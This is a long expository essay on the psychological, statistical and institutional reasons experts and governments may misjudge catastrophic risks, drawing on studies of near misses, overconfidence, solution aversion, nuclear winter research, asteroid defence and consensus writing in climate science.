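In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a 2008 chapter, the AI-safety researcher Yudkowsky describes what psychologists call motivated scepticism, in which people demand stronger evidence for unwelcome conclusions than for welcome ones. In the experiments he cites, students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and reading an apparently balanced set of arguments moved the two sides further apart.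 Students who knew more about politics were more prone to these errors because they could think of more objections.

A geologist may care less about being right about a volcano than those students did about politics, but she could produce the same effect without distorting anything. If she rechecks only the calculations with alarming results, she will correct mistakes that exaggerate the danger and miss those that understate it. A colleague convinced that an eruption is near can overestimate the danger by rechecking only the reassuring results.

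### What uneventful experience teaches

Priors come partly from experience, and people who learn about a risk from experience treat it differently from people who read about it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested this with 100 students at an Israeli university. Half read the odds of each gamble. The other half could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one for real money.

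One problem resembled a decision about insurance. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons. Across six problems, the groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

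Much of this follows arithmetically from small samples. Students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. The historian with records of only 20 epidemics has the same problem.

Later studies found a smaller effect. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, but nearly vanished on one measure when both were risky. A government deciding whether to buy a vaccine stockpile it may never use is choosing between a certain cost and a gamble, so the 20-point figure is probably more relevant.

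*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes a disagreement among researchers about whether small samples explain the whole gap. Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause, but some gap remained even when people had seen outcomes at close to their true frequencies. So a longer record would reduce the error but might not remove it.

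People who read the stated probability of a rare event tend to act as if it were *higher* than it is, so these experiments do not imply that everyone underestimates rare disasters. Nobody has experienced human extinction, and a researcher who knows it only from papers might therefore give it too much weight. An engineer who has worked beside a dangerous machine for 30 uneventful years might give too little weight to the chance of an accident. When people have both read about a risk and lived with it, experience often has more influence, according to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021).

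Personal experience may lead even an expert to underestimate a rare risk. The vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes a seizure in as few as 2 children in 10,000. At that rate, a doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing one seizure, and about 23,000 to be 99% sure of seeing one. A doctor could practice for decades without ever seeing it happen. That experience might serve his patients well, since parents who read about the seizures may fear them too much. But the same experience would mislead him about an equally rare side effect that killed thousands.

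Nearly 800,000 people live in the zone most exposed to Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. Volcanologists' warnings and offers of cash have not persuaded them to leave. A resident who has lived through 20 quiet years can correctly be more than 99.9% sure that tomorrow will be quiet, but he would be wrong to be as sure about the next 50 years. If the volcano erupted in 2% of years, tomorrow would still almost certainly be quiet, but the chance of 50 quiet years would be only 36%. Residents may also stay for their jobs and families, so their staying doesn't prove that they think the risk is low.

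### Floods larger than the last one

People who have experienced a disaster can still underestimate the next one. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates studied people who lived on flood plains, and Yudkowsky quotes his conclusion that they were "very much prisoners of their experience". They seemed not to worry about losses larger than those recent floods had caused. Kates suggested that they could not picture a flood that had never happened.

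Future floods can be worse than any recent one. If a river's floods follow the same pattern from one century to the next, the worst flood of the past century and the next is equally likely to fall in either one. A town that builds its walls to the height of the past century's worst flood therefore has an even chance of seeing water come over them in the next.

Protection against small floods can make people underestimate the risk of large ones. Yudkowsky cites research from 1978 which found that dams and levees reduced the number of floods but made people feel safe enough to take fewer precautions. Each remaining flood then did so much more damage that average yearly losses rose. The memory of a disaster also fades. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of 1,300 settlements in which people moved to safer ground after a major flood, but the second generation moved back towards the river.

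For a while, though, a recent disaster can make people more careful. Young drivers drove less riskily for at least two months after a severe collision, but risky driving rose again in the third month. South Koreans mostly ignored 147 North Korean missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, but they reacted to Covid-19 faster than people in most other countries. Many observers attribute this to a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, which the authorities had handled badly. People's worry may depend more on which disasters they remember than on which are most likely.

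### Near misses

A near miss is an event that avoided disaster only by luck. People often notice that disaster was avoided and overlook how close it came. In 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged it at launch. According to ScienceBlog, foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches without causing disaster. If every strike had the same chance of destroying the shuttle, seven harmless strikes would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 35%. But engineers could have taken those launches as proof that foam was harmless.

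In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager got similar ratings for a near miss and a success, and much worse ratings for a failure, although only chance separated the near miss from the failure. In later experiments, all participants received data on failures, and some also received information about past near misses. Those who received the extra information felt safer and chose the riskier option more often.

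The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people took more risks when they saw near misses as disasters that did *not* occur, and became more cautious when they saw them as disasters that *almost* occurred. This matters for nuclear weapons because an officer can describe a false missile alarm as proof that the safeguards work or as a war that nearly began, and both descriptions may be true.

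Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of Bertha and Fran, two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Bertha came first and missed the state, but the researchers found no sign that the false alarm made residents less willing to evacuate for Fran.

Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports that Dillon, Tinsley and their colleague Peter Madsen studied airline data from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before. This is less encouraging for global catastrophes than for aviation, which has had many accidents to learn from. No false alarm has ever started a nuclear war, so nobody can point to an accident that would make people take false alarms seriously.

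### Biases that raise estimates

Yudkowsky's chapter is probably the best-known attempt to apply this kind of psychology to extinction. He starts with availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody can remember an extinction, so he suggests that people may underestimate the risk. But in the experiments he cites, people often greatly overestimated rare causes of death, and their errors closely followed newspaper coverage. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which actually kills about 16 times as many. Availability should therefore lower estimates for a danger nobody talks about and raise them for one that is constantly in the news.

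In a 2025 review, Davies and Roy-Stang apply this to AI. A policymaker who has just watched a film about killer robots may overestimate the danger, and one who has read many company statements about safety testing may underestimate it. These examples are predictions for now, and Davies and Roy-Stang propose experiments to find out how these biases affect AI specialists.

Detail can also make a disaster seem more likely. In 1982 one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would also suspend relations. The second event is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely, but the forecasters gave it a higher probability. The same error adds credibility to step-by-step accounts of how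 an AI system seizes power or a virus escapes from a laboratory, and to detailed explanations of why these things could never happen.

People tend to underestimate the probability of events that could happen in many ways. If seven independent hazards each have a 10% chance of striking, the chance that at least one does is 52%, which is higher than most people guess. Yudkowsky points out that extinction is such an event. A specialist who examines each hazard separately and finds each one unlikely may therefore underestimate the total risk, although a specialist with one vivid scenario in mind may overestimate the probability of that scenario.

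Scope neglect affects the response to a disaster more than the estimate of its probability. When researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In a study of drinking water, people would pay only four times as much to prevent 600 times as many deaths. An official could accept that a pandemic might kill 100 million people instead of 10 million and barely change the budget for it.

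Yudkowsky also thinks that extinction puts people in a different frame of mind, a "separate magisterium" where their ordinary moral reactions stop. Someone who would never hurt a child may respond to the end of humanity by wondering whether the species deserves to survive. This is his own observation, and he noted that there was no experimental research on the psychology of existential risk. Even if he is right, these people may be calm about extinction without thinking it unlikely.

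His list isn't enough to tell whether a given estimate is too low, because some of the biases raise estimates and others lower them, and nobody knows how large each one is for a particular expert. He makes a similar point himself, arguing that a critic who suspects an expert of bias should first look for a factual error, and that the expert's psychology hardly matters if there isn't one.

### Whether experts do better

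Most of these experiments tested students or members of the public, and legal scholars disagree about whether the results apply to experts. Cass Sunstein generally holds that experts are less vulnerable to such biases. David Dana replies that the differences are small and that experts face complex questions, where people rely most on mental short cuts. He adds that experts tend to be more overconfident than lay people. Johnson sides with Dana, but he has reason to emphasise experts' failings because he is arguing that courts should review the risks agencies take.

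The near-miss findings have the best direct support. NASA staff judged the lucky manager much as students did, and Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes research on floods and hurricanes in which professional risk experts also took fewer precautions after a near miss. The evidence on learning from experience comes largely from students choosing between small gambles. It plausibly applies to specialists too, but this is less certain.

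Experts are also overconfident in their own fields. Yudkowsky cites a study that asked seven leading geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it. The way experts are questioned may be part of the problem. If they give a best guess before a range, they anchor on the guess and make the range too narrow. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first major attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents, questioned experts this way.

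Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, which can make a disaster look far less likely without changing their best guess. Suppose a scientist expects 3 °C of warming and describes her uncertainty with a bell curve. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1 °C, the chance of more than 5 °C is about 1 in 44. If overconfidence leads her to halve the standard deviation, the chance falls to about 1 in 30,000. This is probably the clearest way in which a general human failing lowers estimates of catastrophic risk, at least among experts who already think catastrophe is unlikely. Overconfidence would make an expert who expects disaster too sure that it will happen.

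Experts can also overestimate risk. In a study of 1,531 patients with a cough, doctors gave one group an average 88% chance of pneumonia, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it. Doctors may learn to lean towards alarm because missing pneumonia can kill a patient, while wrongly suspecting it usually wastes only the cost of an X-ray. Yudkowsky offers one of his own forecasts as another warning. He once gave a 90% chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, and later called the statement "complete gibberish".

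By contrast, the experts in Johnson's historical cases underestimated what could happen. When the chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that uranium might split, Enrico Fermi dismissed the idea. Later, when Leo Szilard proposed that fission could set off a chain reaction, Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. At the first atomic bomb test, the chemist George Kistiakowsky expected a yield of about 1 kiloton. His own safety depended on that estimate, since he stood in the open five miles away, but the yield was 18.6 kilotons. However, Johnson chose cases in which the doubters were mistaken, and a fair count would include all the far-fetched dangers that physicists dismissed correctly.

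### Beliefs that are comfortable to hold

The causes described so far can lower an estimate even when nobody wants it to be low, but economists have also studied people who do want that. In 2005 Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker published a model in which optimistic people enjoy looking ahead but make worse decisions, because they prepare for the wrong future.

A simplified version shows how this could lead the specialist to believe 2% when the evidence supports 4%. Suppose each percentage point of risk she believes in causes her one unit of worry. Underestimating the risk also harms her, but a small error does very little harm because it changes only decisions where the options were almost equally good. Suppose this harm, in the same units, is a quarter of the square of her error in percentage points.

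| She believes | Worry avoided | Cost of worse decisions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 0 |

She is best off believing 2%. If other people bore half the harm from her bad decisions, she would be best off believing 0%. This is worrying for global catastrophes, because other people bear nearly all the harm when one expert is wrong. In Roland Bénabou's model of groupthink, denial can also spread through an organisation. If colleagues make a danger worse by ignoring it, the truth becomes more frightening, and each person has more reason to deny it.

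The same model explains why someone might refuse free information. The specialist who believes the risk is 2% would lose a unit of net gain if a measurement convinced her it was 4%, so she does better not to look, and her underestimate leads her to underexamine the risk. In standard decision theory, by contrast, a free measurement cannot leave a person worse off on average, because she can always ignore it. Some people also avoid a subject to escape dread, or because they dislike the remedy, which psychologists call solution aversion.

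The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that it applies to specialists in catastrophic risk. Nobody consciously picks a belief from a table; under the model, people only behave as if they did. Yudkowsky suggests that the horror of extinction may drive people to search for reasons why it won't happen, but he offers this as one possibility among many. Many specialists have also chosen careers studying frightening subjects, which is hard to explain if dread drives them. A researcher whose reputation depends on warnings might find good news more uncomfortable than bad.

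A case from the Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to identify motives. In 1942 Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. His superior, Arthur Compton, knew that a runaway reaction there would be a disaster and decided not to tell the university's president. Compton later explained that the president could only have said no, "and this answer would have been wrong". He was avoiding the judgment of someone with less to gain from the experiment, though not information in the strict sense, since he had considered the danger himself.

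## How the lack of an acceptable solution discourages belief and research

Compton kept the reactor question from the university's president because he did not want the likely answer. In solution aversion, people go further and doubt the danger itself because they dislike the remedy. Studying a danger can also seem to have little point when no remedy is known. The evidence for solution aversion comes mostly from experiments on the American public. It is much less certain that solution aversion explains what scientists and governments neglect.

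### Experiments on unwelcome remedies

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tried to explain why American Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. They suspected that Republicans object less to the idea of warming than to the usual remedies. In one of their four studies, participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century and then evaluated a policy to address this. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, an account from the researchers' own university, reports that 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for example through green technology. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

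Another of the studies, on violent home break-ins, found a similar effect among liberals. When the proposed remedy was looser gun laws rather than tighter ones, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen. Campbell concluded that people on both the left and the right deny facts that threaten their ideologies.

The experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, and the researchers called for larger samples. If about 30 Republicans read each version of the climate policy, the 33-point gap would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so the true gap could be as small as 10 points or as large as 56. The statement also specified an amount of warming, so a Republican who expected 2 degrees would have counted among the 78% who did not accept it.

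Later experiments support the general idea. *Not My Pandemic* (2021) tested 438 Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the researchers drew attention to government regulation. Liberals were less likely to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when the researchers drew attention to market-based solutions. Only the result for conservatives is solution aversion in the strict sense, because a person can oppose authorising a vaccine and still think the disease is dangerous.

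In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) ran four more experiments, using issues on which liberals and conservatives did not differ at first. The two groups' views diverged once the researchers paired an issue with a solution that suited one ideology. Some participants played the problem down because they disliked the solution, and others exaggerated it because they liked the solution, an effect the researchers call "solution attraction". The experiments measured how important or worrying people found an issue, not how likely they thought it was, but how important people find a danger probably affects whether they read about it or fund work on it.

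Campbell argued that a proposed solution should not, logically, influence belief in the problem. That is true if the reader already trusts whoever describes the problem, but a remedy can also reveal something about the person proposing it. A Republican who reads a warning and then a call for a carbon tax may infer that an activist wrote both, and give the warning less weight. He might be wrong about the author, but it is not irrational to trust a partisan source less. Some participants may also have used the temperature question to express opposition to the tax. If either explanation is right, the effect is still real, but it would probably be weaker in a specialist who can check the calculations herself.

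### Warnings that offer no way out

In 2011 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported an experiment on how people respond to a frightening message that offers no solution. A catastrophe that ruins the lives of innocent people contradicts the belief that the world is just and people generally get what they deserve. Among people who held this belief strongly, a dire message about climate change reduced scepticism if it presented the problem as solvable and increased scepticism if it did not. People who held the belief weakly did not show this pattern.

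Willer and Feinberg later questioned their own result. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) explained that the original studies had too few participants to be reliable and that public opinion had changed since, and proposed replications with a total of 6,860 people. Only a large difference can be distinguished from chance in a small study, so small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, and the 2011 finding is weak evidence on its own.

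Frightening messages do not always drive people away. Nearly 250 researchers tested climate messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries and found that dire messages did the most to make people willing to share climate information, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). But sharing a message is easy, and people may do it without changing their own beliefs.

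### The rise and fall of nuclear winter research

Nuclear winter is the best case for asking whether an unwelcome remedy can also discourage research. It is the severe cooling that could follow a nuclear war if smoke blocked the sunlight. Nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and burning wood, plastics and oil would produce soot (black carbon). The heat of the fires would carry some of it upwards, and sunlight would warm the dark particles and probably lift them further. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere but hardly affects the stratosphere above, so soot that got that high could spread around the world and stay for years, cooling the land and reducing rainfall.

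Nobody can safely test the whole sequence, and the uncertainties multiply. If the area burned, the fuel in that area, the share of fuel that becomes soot and the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere could each be half or double the best guess, the amount of soot in the stratosphere could be anything from a sixteenth of the best guess to 16 times as much. Much also depends on whether a firestorm forms, which is a mass fire that draws in wind from every side, burns nearly everything inside it and sends smoke very high.

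*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), by Scouras, Ice and Proper of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, traces the history of the idea that smoke from a nuclear war would cool the Earth. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks described the smoke but did not estimate the cooling. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues estimated it in *Science* the following year. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war between the United States and the Soviet Union lowered land temperatures to about −20 °C within roughly a month and kept them below average for 300 days. Critics objected that the model had only one dimension, ignored feedbacks and poorly represented how rain removes smoke.

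The US government took the claim seriously. Congress held several hearings and ordered the Department of Defense to review the science, then asked for the review again the next year. A separate law required talks with the Soviet Union about joint studies. Over about eight years, more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia produced 11 comprehensive studies. Many found less drastic cooling than Sagan's group had, but most found significant effects worldwide. In the early 1990s, better models still predicted that land would cool by an average of 10 to 20 °C.

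By 1994 researchers had essentially stopped publishing major papers on nuclear winter, although no one had disproved the central claim that a nuclear war could fundamentally change the climate, and the United States and Russia still had very large arsenals. Major work resumed in 2007, when a group including Brian Toon and Alan Robock modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that little more than one megaton of explosives could cool the world by an average of 1.25 °C for years and cut rainfall and snowfall by 10%. The same group then used a modern climate model to study much larger amounts of smoke, like those in the Cold War studies, and found cooling of 7 to 8 °C. A different model gave consistent results in 2019. Most later studies of an India–Pakistan war agreed with the group's findings, although one from the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos found no nuclear winter.

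The revival attracted much less official attention. In the 1980s, government bodies such as the Department of Energy and the Defense Nuclear Agency provided most of the money. Later funders included a Swiss government task force on disarmament, Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and the Open Philanthropy Project, a private funder. The US government still provided some money. General science grants supported the 2007 work, and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons paid for two later studies. Congress also ordered a new assessment from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It appeared in 2025, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pointed out in May 2026 that the Academies' previous comprehensive study dated from 1985. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

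### Why governments lost interest

Scouras and colleagues offer four hypotheses about why government interest in nuclear winter faded: the end of the Cold War made a large nuclear war seem unlikely, nobody agreed on what to do about nuclear winter, the science remained uncertain, and politics had influenced the debate from the start. They based these hypotheses on scientific papers, policy papers and government reports but did not search for classified studies, so governments may have stayed more interested than they appeared.

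Scouras and colleagues consider the end of the Cold War the principal cause of the decline in publications, and it probably explains why so little happened in the 1990s. But their own count shows that most of the decline came earlier. The number of publications peaked soon after 1983 and had fallen to one or two a year by 1987, when the two superpowers still had enormous arsenals aimed at each other. The end of the Cold War also can't easily explain why interest stayed low after relations with Russia and China worsened, and Scouras and colleagues concede that this explanation has become less convincing with time.

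A simpler reason for the early decline is that researchers had done what they could with their computers. The climate models of the 1980s were crude and relied on broad assumptions. The 2007 group had far more computing power and models that linked the atmosphere to the land and sea. New arsenals in India and Pakistan had also raised a new question. This would explain much of the timing even if nobody was reluctant to believe bad news, but it would not explain why governments left so much of the later funding to others.

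Solution aversion could have played a part in the disagreement over policy. Scientists often ended their papers by recommending large cuts in nuclear arsenals, complete disarmament or treaties against targeting cities. Sagan wanted the world's arsenals to stay below the number of warheads that could cause a nuclear winter, which he put at between 500 and 2,000. Many officials believed that a large arsenal prevented war, so they saw deep cuts as impractical or even dangerous. Scouras and colleagues also think disarmament is unrealistic and see no substitute for nuclear deterrence, yet they take the science seriously and want more research. Rejecting the remedy therefore doesn't require rejecting the science, but it is unclear how many officials rejected the science because they objected to the remedy.

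Scouras and colleagues believe that nuclear winter science "suffers from being inconvenient", because some people who disliked the policies it implied found it easier to question the science. They add that many other scientific questions arguably remain more uncertain even after decades of research. Their reading of the record is reasonable, but it is a judgment about motives. Campbell and Kay showed participants the same warning with two different remedies and compared the answers. No one ran a similar test on nuclear winter by presenting it to one group of officials with disarmament as the remedy and to another with larger food reserves.

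Some officials had no need to deny the danger of nuclear winter, because they could fit it into policies they already favoured. The Department of Defense concluded in 1985 that the possible climatic effects only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and warned against relaxing deterrence. President Reagan used nuclear winter to justify his missile defence programme. Soviet officials used it to argue for their own arms control proposals, but an American political scientist told Congress that there was no public sign it had changed Soviet military doctrine or civil defence. These officials had little reason to pay for more research, because they had already drawn the conclusion they wanted. If this was common, research was neglected less because officials disbelieved the danger than because further findings would not have changed their policies.

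Scientific uncertainty alone is a puzzling explanation for cutting research, because uncertainty is usually a reason to do more of it. It makes more sense combined with the dislike of disarmament. An official who would have to give up weapons if nuclear winter were real has good reason to demand strong proof, since disarming by mistake could be disastrous. But he also has good reason to want that proof, and cutting the research prevents him from getting it.

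Sagan's politics made it easier for officials to dismiss him. He was the scientist most active in drawing policy conclusions from nuclear winter, and critics believed he was using it to promote views he already held. There was some reason to discount his announcement, since an opponent of nuclear weapons might accept such a result too quickly, but less reason to discount the research that followed, because most of the scientists involved did not engage heavily in politics. According to Scouras and colleagues, the idea that politics alone drove the science is largely discredited.

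Whether advocacy lowers a scientist's credibility depends on the subject. In *Controversy matters*, a 2017 experiment, people read opinion pieces by a scientist that either gave only information or also argued for a solution. Arguing for a controversial solution lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 points when the topic was flu but raised it by 0.26 points when the topic was severe weather. Arguing for an uncontroversial solution raised it on two of the four topics, severe weather and climate change. Sagan was trying to persuade officials to carry out a highly controversial solution, so he may have lost more credibility than the scientist in the experiment, but these results don't establish that.

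### Asteroids that engineers can deflect, and those they cannot

Research on asteroids has gone better. Scientists proposed in 1980 that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and Marks (2022) writes in *The Worst Case* that this gave people the sense that they should and could do something about such impacts. Workshops and a mandate from Congress followed, and a comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994 added urgency. Astronomers set out to find 90% of nearby objects more than 1 km across, and found no large object on course to hit the Earth for at least a century. They then turned to smaller objects that could still destroy a city or a region. More than a million of these may come near the Earth, and astronomers were tracking about 25,000 when Marks wrote. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

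Marks, a philosopher, argues that this policy neglects the worst case, an object about 10 km across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs. If such an object came from the outer solar system, astronomers might not see it until it was about as close to the Sun as Jupiter is. It could then reach the Earth in less than a year, too little time to build a mission from scratch. Nuclear explosives are the only mature technology that could stop it, so Marks wants them kept ready for launch. He suggests that officials may concentrate on smaller objects partly because they dislike this remedy.

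Solution aversion could explain why officials focus on smaller asteroids, which are easier to deflect. But smaller asteroids also hit the Earth far more often, so officials who cared only about frequency would choose the same targets. Astronomers also searched for the largest objects first, long before anyone had tested a way to deflect even a small one, which counts against a simple version of the theory. The success of that search is a good reason to worry less about large asteroids now, although it offers little protection against an undiscovered comet.

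Marks objects that officials rank impacts by probability instead of expected loss, but a rough calculation shows that his remedy might do more harm than good. If an object of this size hits once every 100 million years and would kill all 8.3 billion people, the expected loss is 83 deaths a year. If keeping nuclear devices ready for launch raised the annual chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people by one in a million, it would add 100 expected deaths a year, more than a perfect defence could prevent. Someone who gives great weight to future generations could still prefer the defence, since the war would leave survivors and the impact might not.

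Marks acknowledges that nuclear devices are dangerous, but he doubts that waiting for a better technology would help, because anything powerful enough to push a large asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Even a peaceful mission could cause a crisis. For example, an American attempt to deflect an asteroid could move its predicted point of impact to Moscow before moving it off the Earth. These are good reasons to study the politics of deflection early, but weaker reasons to have rockets with nuclear devices ready now.

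### When research on an unsolved danger is worthless

A respectable argument for ignoring a danger that nobody can do anything about is that research costs money and a more accurate forecast of an unavoidable disaster saves no one. Economists and decision theorists assess such arguments by calculating the value of information, which is how much better a person's decisions would turn out, on average, with the information than without it.

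Suppose a country faces a 10% chance of a famine that would cost it $100 billion. It could prevent the famine entirely by buying a food reserve for $12 billion, but the expected loss is only $10 billion, so it doesn't buy the reserve. Now suppose a study could show whether the chance is really 1% or 19%, with each answer equally likely. If it is 1%, the country still won't buy. If it is 19%, the expected loss is $19 billion, so buying the reserve saves $7 billion. Because that answer has an even chance, the study is worth $3.5 billion before subtracting its own cost, even though the best decision without it was to do nothing.

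The value of the study depends on the available remedy.

| What the country could do | Without the study | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 19% | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a reserve for $12 billion | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Buys | $3.5 billion |
| Buy a reserve for $25 billion | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Zero |
| Buy a reserve for $500 million | Buys | Buys | Buys | Zero |
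| Nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Zero |

Defenders of ignorance have the bottom row in mind, where the study is worthless. It is equally worthless when the reserve costs $500 million, because the country should buy the reserve whatever the study finds. It is also worthless if the government has decided to reject the reserve regardless of the evidence, but then the government is at fault, not the research.

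Even the bottom row assumes that nobody will find a remedy. Suppose research had a 5% chance of discovering how to prevent the famine for $2 billion, perhaps with crops that grow in dim light. At a 10% risk of famine, that discovery would save $8 billion on average, so a 5% chance of making it is worth $400 million. Research on a danger is therefore worthless only if it can neither change a choice nor reveal a new remedy. These conditions are hard to meet, especially for dangers that people create, because people can at least choose to create less danger.

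The argument does justify spending first on hazards with a ready remedy, if the same money would save more lives there. But it cannot justify a lower estimate of the other dangers, because a country with a 10% chance of famine still has that chance if it can do nothing about it.

Neither of the conditions that would make research worthless holds for nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues list measures short of disarmament that might reduce the harm, including food stocks, seed banks and changes to targets and weapon yields. They recommend studying most of these before adopting them, because nobody knows how well they would work or how they would affect deterrence. Governments without nuclear weapons could also use the results. In the Bulletin's series, Florian Ulrich Jehn, who led the counts of warming levels in IPCC reports, argues that these countries are right to prepare for a nuclear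 winter, although they have no say in whether it happens. A food reserve wouldn't require nuclear-armed countries to give up any warheads, so people who object to Sagan's remedy have no obvious reason to object to it.

More research could also become a substitute for action if a government keeps asking for certainty, as Scouras and colleagues warn. Deciding in advance which findings would justify a food reserve, for example, would make it harder to keep delaying.

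Information can even do harm when other people react to it. Free information never makes someone who decides alone worse off on average, but nuclear powers watch each other. If the United States publicised the risk of nuclear winter, its adversaries might conclude that it would be too afraid to use its weapons, and Scouras and colleagues suggest this is one reason it does not publicise the risk. The Bulletin raises a different worry, that research on limited wars that might not cause a nuclear winter could make leaders more willing to fight such a war. Both concerns are reasons to think carefully about what to publish, but they are weaker reasons not to do the research, because a leader who wrongly believes that a small nuclear war would spare the climate may also be more willing to start one.

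## How scientific norms and consensus writing remove alarming possibilities

Officials who opposed disarmament had a reason to play down nuclear winter. Scientists who have no stake in how a danger is addressed may still understate it, because their colleagues admire restraint and because governments often want reports with many authors that every author can accept. Most of the evidence comes from climate science, where researchers can compare some of the projections the IPCC has published since 1990 with what happened.

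### The least-drama hypothesis

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed that scientists err on the side of least drama, demanding more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. This differs from ordinary caution, which would lead a scientist to distrust a very low forecast of sea-level rise as much as a very high one. She would then sometimes overestimate the rise and sometimes underestimate it.

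The proposed cause is that scientists learn to prize objectivity, self-control and dispassion, values that usually serve science well. Because an emotional response to a collapsing ice sheet feels unprofessional, a scientist may treat evidence for the collapse with extra suspicion. Concern for reputation also encourages caution. The climate modeller James Hansen suggested that scientists fear "crying wolf" more than "fiddling while Rome burns" because the first danger feels more immediate. Brysse and colleagues also suspected that women are penalised more than men for sounding alarmed, but they left that question to later research.

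Statistical convention can add to the bias. Researchers usually guard more carefully against false positives than against missing real effects. Suppose a study finds that an ice sheet is adding 0.3 mm a year to sea level, with a standard error of 0.2 mm. That result falls short of the usual 95% threshold, so a strict author reports no significant contribution. A colleague who builds a projection from significant results then adds nothing for the ice sheet, even though the best estimate is still 0.3 mm a year. The threshold helps prevent false discoveries, but it is a poor rule for forecasting because leaving out an effect amounts to assuming it is zero.

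Brysse and colleagues use the dispute over what killed the dinosaurs to show that the bias does not need political pressure. Many palaeontologists resisted the idea of an asteroid impact, although no industry had a stake in the answer. Dale Russell, a palaeontologist who took part in the debate, attributed their reserve to a preference for explanations that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". But geologists had come to associate sudden catastrophes with miracles and biblical floods in the 19th century, and they built their science around gradual change. Virologists and computer scientists have no such tradition, so the dinosaur case is weak evidence about other fields.

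### A false alarm over the Arctic

In January 1992 NASA scientists found very high levels of chlorine monoxide, a sign of ozone-destroying chemistry, far above the Arctic. Spring sunlight could set off severe ozone loss, so on 3 February they warned in a press release that a hole like the one over Antarctica might form. They were right about the chemistry, but no hole appeared that year because the late winter was warmer than expected and the icy cloud particles on which key reactions take place mostly didn't form.

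The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another US agency hinted at "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman then promised not to issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". In the winter of 2010–11, after an unusually long cold spell, Arctic ozone fell to its lowest recorded level, and the hole was comparable to those in some Antarctic years.

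NASA had warned that an ozone hole could form, and a mild spring without one doesn't refute that. If the chance was 40%, a hole was more likely not to form. A scientist who expects the public to treat every such outcome as a blunder has good reason to wait for complete evidence before giving a warning, but for some hazards the evidence is complete only after the harm is done.

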